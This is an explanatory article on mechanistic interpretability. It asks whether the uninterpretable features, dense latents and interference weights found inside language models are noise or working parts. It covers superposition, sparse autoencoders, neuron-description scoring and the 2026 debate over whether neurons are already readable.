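# Whether the uninterpretable features inside language models are noise or necessary parts

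## Features, dictionaries and where the question comes from

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody decides in advance what any of them will stand for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out afterwards, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program. They look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that may be the units it computes with.

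Researchers have found many features with plain descriptions, such as one that is active on Arabic script. They have also found many that nobody can describe, and a good deal of signal that no known feature accounts for. Some regard this remainder as noise that training left behind or the measuring tool created, while others think the model depends on it. An account of a model that covers only the describable features could be nearly complete if the first group is right, but would be missing working parts if the second is.

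### From tokens to directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both blocks read the residual stream through a linear map and add their results back to it. The stream does no processing of its own but carries information between layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

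In this setting, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation, which determines how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has, so neurons have to share dimensions.

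A vector of $d$ numbers is an arrow in a $d$-dimensional space. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, by adding a multiple of one fixed arrow. A larger multiple means the concept is more strongly present. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present at strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Linear storage is also practical because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step. However, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

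The hypothesis does not specify which directions matter. In theory, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes the neuron the obvious first candidate for a unit of meaning.

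### Why neurons gave way to dictionaries

The individual neuron turned out to be a poor unit for interpreting language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the proposal that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

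Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in networks small enough to understand completely. Take three features, equally important and equally rare, and only two dimensions to put them in. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

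Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, so the stored vector is $(1, 0)$. The network reads each feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, which gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The two negative values are interference, and here a ReLU removes them, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If feature 2 is also present at strength 1, the readings become $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, and the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their directions sum to zero and the network can't recover any of them. The scheme is therefore worthwhile only when the features seldom occur together.

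Toy networks with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored more features when the features were rarer. A network trained on features that were usually present kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Language models seem well suited to storing features this way, since most tokens have nothing to do with any given person or topic, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension. But Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks, and how much superposition real models contain is still disputed.

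Superposition predicts some noise, in the form of faint background interference that carries no information. It also predicts neurons that look muddled to a human reader but help store several useful features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, argues that this polysemanticity need not be a training failure, because the architecture fixes the neuron axes, training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not line up.

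One response would be to build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this, but some neurons still responded to several features, because such neurons can lower cross-entropy loss. This standard measure of how badly a model predicts is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for its own next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model can give the right token a probability of 1 when A is present but only $\tfrac13$ otherwise, for a loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the probability is always $\tfrac12$, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The neuron that fires on two features gives the lower loss even without superposition, so a neuron that is hard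 to describe can be the one that training should produce.

The remaining main option was to take the trained model as it is and search its activations for a dictionary, which is a list of more directions than the model has neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on small models at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues. A year later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4. In the basic version, an activation vector $x$ passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

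$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its value is never negative and is usually zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's direction, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

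The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues also fix every direction at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking the latents and stretching the directions to compensate. Gao and colleagues replace the second term with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero.

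Here is one vector in made-up numbers, with both offsets at zero. Let $x = (2.7,\ 0.8,\ 0.3)$, and let the encoder switch on two latents: one with direction $(1, 0, 0)$ at value 2, and one with direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ at value 1. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1,0,0) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) = (2.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

The reconstruction error is $(0.1,\ 0,\ 0.3)$, with a squared length of 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the sparsity penalty is 0.6, for a total loss of 0.70. The 0.1 comes from the sparsity penalty, because raising the first latent to 2.1 would remove that error but lower the reconstruction term by only 0.01 while adding 0.02 to the penalty. The 0.3 is there because neither active latent points in that direction. The loss function does not measure whether the model used that part of the activation.

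This gives two measures of reconstruction quality, which can disagree. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. (If the average were zero, the example would score about 99%.) The other measure substitutes $\hat{x}$ for $x$ inside the running model and records how much the cross-entropy loss rises. How large that rise seems depends on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss on a scale where 0% corresponds to setting the residual stream to zero. Yet the resulting loss matched that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The compute comparison is more informative, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that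 almost any reconstruction looks good beside it.

Neither measure shows what a particular latent does. To find out, researchers use ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value, and measure what changes. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for which 81% of active tokens were Arabic script, though Arabic script made up only 0.13% of tokens in the dataset. On an example where the latent was active throughout, setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting every Arabic-script token. Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that fired mostly on apostrophes, and the token whose score fell most was "s", as expected if the model uses the latent for words like "let's". In both cases, the effect of removing the latent was consistent with when it fires.

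### The latents that did not fit

Many latents fail every such test, and some of the most conspicuous failures fire far too often. An SAE's training discourages activity, so it is surprising when a latent is active on a third of all tokens. Gao and colleagues manually examined the most active latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an older and much-studied model, and could describe some of them. The two most active, on roughly 40% and 35% of tokens, tracked how late or how early a token came in its context. The third, active on about 30%, marked the first token with a large and nearly constant value. It also took much smaller values elsewhere that looked uninterpretable, and the researchers attributed these to interference. Another, active on about 20%, peaked on repetitive text such as lists of dates, but a random sample of its activations looked unrelated.

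The ten most active latents often also included pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The less active latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and Gao and colleagues conjectured that these latents were symptoms of "optimization failure". The idea is that the more active latent sometimes fires by mistake, say at 0.5, and its opposite fires at 0.5 to cancel it. A better-trained SAE would activate neither. Gao and colleagues did not test this conjecture, and they applied it only to the less active latent in each pair, not to all of the most active latents.

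A year later, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) replied in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that frequently active latents mostly reflect something in the model, and that an SAE uses a pair of opposite latents to reconstruct a single line. A latent cannot be negative, so a quantity that takes both positive and negative values needs one latent for each sign. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, has since derived such pairs from the dictionary-learning objective, using a solvable model of data that vary along one line. This weakens the original conjecture, since a perfectly optimised dictionary can also contain opposite pairs. It doesn't fully support the 2025 paper's title either, because although the line may belong to the model, the SAE is what splits it into two latents. Sun and colleagues also concede that they explained less than half of the frequently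 active latents.

The same disagreement now extends well beyond opposite pairs, to five kinds of opaque signal:

- latents that the dictionary produces and that correspond to nothing the model uses;
- dense latents, which are active on more than about 10% of tokens;
- massive activations, which are extreme and nearly constant values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens;
- reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, like the 0.3 in the example above;
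- weak neuron activations, the small values at which even a neuron with a clear main meaning tends to respond to a mixture of things.

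## What makes a feature uninterpretable

A feature is uninterpretable when current methods give no short description that predicts when it is active or what it does. Interpretability therefore depends on the feature, the method used to study it and the person interpreting the result. For example, a feature that is active on Hungarian legal terms is uninterpretable to someone who doesn't read Hungarian, but a translator would make it interpretable without any change to the model.

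The definition doesn't specify how short the description must be, how accurate its predictions must be, or what text they are tested on. Two researchers who choose different criteria can disagree about whether the same neuron is interpretable without either being wrong.

Some features are also harder to interpret than others. The mildest case is a feature that nobody has described yet, perhaps because nobody has looked at it closely. A harder case is a feature that has a short description, but only in terms of its effect or a mathematical formula, so someone who read the texts that activate it would see no pattern. Entropy neurons, which change how confident the model is without favouring any particular token, are an example. The hardest case is a feature with no short description. An example would be a feature that is active on 500 telephone numbers with nothing in common except that they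 all appeared in the training data. The only way to describe it would be to list every number.

Researchers can show that a feature has a short description by finding one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Information theory shows that no procedure can compute the length of the shortest description of arbitrary data (its Kolmogorov complexity). So "uninterpretable" in a research paper nearly always means that a certain method failed on a certain sample of text. An uninterpretable feature can still be useful. For example, a model that has to recall 500 telephone numbers would need the feature that stores them.

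### How researchers score a description

Large models have far too many neurons for people to read one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, gave the job to GPT-4 and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Their procedure, which later work has mostly adapted, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the neuron was strongly active, with the activation written next to each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
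2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the description was no help.

Here is the scoring step on one short phrase, with made-up numbers and two competing descriptions:

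| | The | ferry | left | the | harbour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "boats and ports" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "the word *ferry*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The second description misses one of the neuron's two strong responses and still scores 0.75. Bills and colleagues treated anything above 0.7 as a good score, because a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variance. They found that 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7 when they mixed excerpts that strongly activated each neuron with random ones, but only 0.2% did when they used random excerpts alone.

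A low score is hard to interpret. The neuron may have no short description, but GPT-4 may also have missed the pattern, or found it and applied it badly. For example, a neuron that fired on every seventh token after a line break would have a short description, but a language model that counts poorly would still get it wrong. High scores are more informative, though they depend on the test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had a model write new text from the description and checked whether the neuron fired on it.

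### How the verdict on neurons changed

Like GPT-4, human raters gave neurons low scores. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score neurons from their small model on a rubric from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Results like these persuaded much of the field to study dictionaries instead.

Researchers returned to neurons in stages. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, so tracing a computation through neurons need not involve more units. This removed one reason to prefer SAEs, but researchers may still be unable to describe the units in a sparse set.

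In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the larger claim that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they stand. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure. The new estimates are for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and they count "poles" instead of neurons. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or about 3.2 million poles, so 2–4% would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

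Cammarata explains the neurons that look muddled by "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops during training, it extends from what it already detects to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it detected two unrelated things, but its development during training explains how they are related.

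Researchers can test recursive generalization against superposition. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated things into the same neuron because they rarely interfere. Knowing one thing a neuron responds to would then give almost no clue to the others, and a smaller network should contain more arbitrary mixtures. If recursive generalization is right, the things a neuron responds to should be related, and a smaller network should have neurons that respond to broader categories. Cammarata reports the second pattern in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, after training versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

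The classic examples of polysemantic neurons came from InceptionV1. One neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with Cammarata, reports that he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture while keeping the model size and training data the same.

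This is good evidence that the messiness of InceptionV1's last layer had an ordinary cause, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have a different architecture and task. It also comes from a repaired network, and the original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. In those layers, he followed the least readable neurons he could find and concluded that they had overgrown into neighbouring territory.

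Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether a neuron that fires on similar idioms in two languages has one job or two. It also depends on how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. In the sets that Cammarata examined most closely, about 97% of strong activations did not look like an arbitrary mixture, but these samples were small. He included an overall number mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he calls it a broad pointer that nobody should optimise for or rely on too heavily.

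The tools can also make a feature look more muddled than it is. An audit tool listed several "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron, but many of these were cases where the next word was "boat". The tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed what the neuron was predicting.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore does not measure how much clearer neurons have become, because the model, the unit and the standard all changed. A neuron that fired on cats when positive and on tax law when negative would now count as two clean poles. Bills and colleagues tested whether a description could predict activations token by token, while the audits checked whether a pole had one main job, which a reader can often judge without being able to predict much. The two figures do show that a large share of the neurons that looked uninterpretable in 2023 would have looked better under another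 method.

### What the critics dispute

Most replies accept that many neurons have recognisable themes but question how much that matters. According to the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

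Auditors may find themes that aren't there, because people are good at finding connections and a long enough chain of associations will join almost any two topics. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as related because of the neuron's history, then the evidence for the link has to come from that history, and an auditor who sees only the finished list could be inventing it. A useful control would be to mix contexts from different neurons and see how often auditors find a common theme in those as well.

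Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whom the news summary also cites, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and the 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling each part of a model does not explain how the parts work together. Cammarata accepts some of this, and says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is mainly about how many neurons each prediction needs, but it also announces a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

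Researchers also disagree about whether theory predicts overlapping features in neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects them in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons. This is partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. On this view, a model could have readable neurons but a residual stream that is hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the older position that each neuron contributes to several features, which vary with context.

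### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the inputs that make a neuron fire, but what the neuron then adds to the residual stream can have a simple description even when the inputs do not. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One of its neurons fires on two unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. The tool is called John the Ripper, and tradition names John as the author of that Gospel.

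An existing automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron is hard to interpret from its inputs and would look badly explained or polysemantic under the usual scoring method, but a single word describes its effect.

Shone and Dunlap read outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the lens a few months earlier to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change to each number in the middle of a computation changes each number at the end. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which turns a vector from inside the model into a list of words. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it lists the words that the neuron pushes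 the model towards.

Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations of neurons by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a description made at one layer usually holds at others. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

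The 1% figure counts only cases where a neuron contributes two concepts at once, so it misses a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also note that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the lens's average, and they developed a version that mostly discards them. Because the lens translates vectors into words, it is poorly suited to a neuron whose effect has no word, such as one that only changes the model's confidence. Still, the "John" neuron shows that a description of a neuron's inputs is different from a description of its effects, and that a neuron can have one without the other.

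### A network that only mathematics could describe

Some features are completely regular even though no word describes their inputs or outputs. The best-understood example comes from a very small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The network learned to do this almost perfectly, but its method was not obvious from its internal numbers.

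Suppose a signal inside such a network follows the formula $\cos(2\pi \cdot 35a/113)$, where $a$ is one of the two inputs. It is strongest when $a$ is 0. The next strongest inputs are 42 and 71, then 29 and 84, then 13 and 100. An observer who looked for what these inputs have in common, as automated interpretation does with text, would probably call the signal noise. The pattern appears only after multiplying each input by 35 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, $35 \times 42 = 1470$, which leaves a remainder of 1, so 42 lands right next to 0.

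Nanda and colleagues found the pattern with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nearly all of the network's activity was in a handful of waves, and the algorithm turned out to be trigonometry:

1. The network represents each input $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for five frequencies: $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the sum, using identities such as $\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$.
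3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer adds up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies, with a weight for each.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. With equal weights, the two scores add up to about 0.01 for this answer, compared with 2 for the right one.

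Ablating any one of the five frequencies in these waves made the network's predictions worse, while ablating everything else did not. The strange activations, which an observer might have dismissed as noise, implemented the network's algorithm.

The case shows that looking like noise is weak evidence of being noise, but not how often a language model's opaque features follow a hidden formula. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what task their network performed, and modular arithmetic has a natural connection to waves on a circle, but nobody has a comparable hint about what a given neuron in Qwen3-32B might be computing.

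### Descriptions that sound right and fail elsewhere

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong description of a feature that has a different one or none at all. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model, by the common method of reading the sentences that most activate a neuron. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often shared a clear theme, but its top sentences in another dataset often shared a different, equally clear theme. Directions made by combining several neurons behaved the same way.

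Part of the cause is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings near one another, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be similar. A different dataset occupies a different part of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the same direction. Each dataset also covers only a narrow slice of English. The theme a reader sees can therefore come from the sentences near the edge of one dataset, even if the direction has no such meaning in the model. Similarly, dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can produce latents that have plausible descriptions.

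An automated score does not remove this problem if the new excerpts come from the same collection as the old ones, because a wrong description will then predict well for the same reason it looked convincing. Testing on excerpts with strong activations makes the problem worse, which is one reason so many of the neurons that passed in the GPT-2 XL study failed on random text.

The objection applies to the new optimism about neurons as well. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, argues that an explanation earns its keep by predicting behaviour in novel situations, and should be more informative than simply reading the prompt. The reply proposes several kinds of text on which to try descriptions of neurons:

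- patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process;
- strings of random words;
- "glitch tokens", rare tokens that set off strange behaviour;
- system prompts and other documents that a developer emphasised in training;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

These are also the texts on which developers most want warning of unexpected behaviour. A description of the *Titanic* neuron could be accurate on encyclopedia articles and most other text the model processes, yet fail on a jailbreak.

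## What it means for a feature to be noise

There may be something to describe even when every attempt to describe a feature has failed. People who call a feature noise can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who call a feature noise may mean that it is an artefact of the measuring tool. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents will produce 16 million directions whatever the model contains, so some of them may not match anything the model uses.

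People who call a feature noise may mean interference between overlapping features, which belongs to the model. Under the definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), interference disturbs the reading of one feature only on inputs where an overlapping feature is present.

"Noise" can also mean leftovers from training that have no function. Some of the model's initial random values may have survived training, or the model may have learned one solution, replaced it with a better one and kept parts of the old one.

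Finally, noise may mean variation that later layers don't use. Suppose the residual stream at some layer reflected the number of commas so far, but nothing after that layer used this information. A researcher could accurately measure the number from the residual stream, but removing it wouldn't change the text the model writes.

| Meaning of "noise" | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
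| Artefact of the tool | The feature changes or disappears when someone retrains the tool on the same model | Tools that work in different ways find the same feature, and changing it has a specific effect on the model |
| Interference | Removing the unwanted effect lowers the loss or leaves it alone, and a second model trained from a different random start has different interference | Removing it reliably raises the loss |
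| Residue of training | The part resembles the model's initial random values or dates from an earlier solution, and removing it does no harm | Removing it raises the loss |
| Ignored variation | Changing the activation in this direction, within its normal range, leaves the output the same | The output changes |

Retraining a dictionary can expose an artefact, but it can't show whether the model itself contains interference or residue. Interference differs from ignored variation because it can make the output worse.

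Each of these claims is easier to refute than to prove. If altering a direction changes the output on even one text, later layers don't always ignore that direction, but seeing no change on a thousand texts doesn't rule out an effect on another.

### Would training remove anything useless?

One reason to doubt that large models contain much noise is that training should have got rid of it. The argument goes like this:

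1. Training changes a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss.
2. A useless part costs something. It may interfere with useful parts, take up room they could use, or add to the penalty that many training methods place on large weights.
3. So training removes useless parts, and whatever remains after long training is useful.

The first premise is roughly true, but it gives training no hold on a part that has no effect. Each training step changes a weight $w$ in proportion to its gradient $\partial L/\partial w$, which is how fast the loss changes as $w$ changes. If $w$ has no effect on the loss, the gradient is zero and $w$ stays where it is. (A zero gradient doesn't prove that a weight is useless, since a weight that is already at its best value has a zero gradient too. Removing that weight would still raise the loss.)

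The second premise depends largely on weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w_t\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a gradient of zero, the weight after $t$ steps is $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times its starting value. Take $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ as an illustration. A useless weight would keep 74% of its size after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. Learning rates usually fall during training, which slows the decay further.

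Weight decay does sometimes completely remove what a network no longer needs. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 first memorised its training examples, and weight decay removed the memorised solution only after the trigonometric algorithm had formed. That network's weight decay was much stronger than the decay in this illustration.

Even if both premises held, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a useless effect can be inseparable from useful ones. If the same parameters produce one harmful effect and several helpful ones, training will keep them as long as the help outweighs the harm. This should be very common in a model with superposition.

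The argument is more convincing as a claim about the size of harmful effects. Training creates strong pressure to correct a part that does a lot of harm, but little or no pressure to correct one that does hardly any. We should therefore expect large harmful effects to be rare and small ones to be common.

### Interference weights

The equilateral triangle that stores three features in two dimensions also shows why training can't always remove interference. Multiplying the three directions together gives the effective connection from each feature to each reading:

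$$U = W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s map each feature to its own reading, and the $-\tfrac12$s are interference weights. The network would do better with zeros in place of the $-\tfrac12$s, but it stores three directions in a plane rather than $U$ itself, and those directions can't all be perpendicular to each other.

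How noisy this arrangement looks depends on the method used to decode it. Shi and colleagues discuss the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension. If the features point in opposite directions, the stored number is $x_1 - x_2$. A linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder treats positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2, and its errors nearly vanish as the features become rarer. So a researcher using a linear method could report heavy interference in a signal that the model's next layer decodes almost perfectly.

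Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) define interference in two ways in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The first definition is the difference between a model's actual weights and the ideal weights it would have if features didn't have to share dimensions. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. They trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was present 2% of the time. In two networks trained from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

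Comparing two models is a useful test, but a match between them isn't conclusive. Olah and colleagues found that some toy networks settle into the same arrangement every time, so their interference would match too.

#### A tiny language model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a small language model with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a dictionary trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. They then computed the direct connections among tokens, positions, dictionary features and next-token scores. There are about 331 million of these "virtual weights", more than a hundred for every parameter. Each is a product of the model's own matrices, so training can't adjust one without changing others.

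They judged virtual weights by two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, in either direction, averaged over a large sample of text. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. This weight can't be an artefact of the dictionary, because it connects two tokens without passing through any dictionary feature.

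The weight survived training because it did little harm. Other parts of the model overrode it, and it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. A weight's size was a poor guide in other cases too. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest connections to Arabic script. Another feature, active on line breaks in code, got its largest inputs from the token's position, through two paths that almost cancelled each other out. However, the largest connections of a Chinese-text feature were sensible.

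Turner and colleagues found that many of the virtual weights across the whole model do almost nothing. They removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

For comparison, the trained model's loss was 3.38, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32.

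Turner and colleagues also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled virtual weights. About 48% helped on average and about 13% had no effect, which leaves roughly 40% that were harmful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about a thirteenth of the total help. In every family of connections, the most helpful weight they sampled had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

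This is what we would expect from the argument from training pressure, restated as a claim about size. It also shows that noise can be abundant but have little effect on what a model does. Even with the noise removed, the model is still complex. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 2.4% of the 331 million virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total help, but that is still about 8 million connections, well over twice the number of parameters in the original model.

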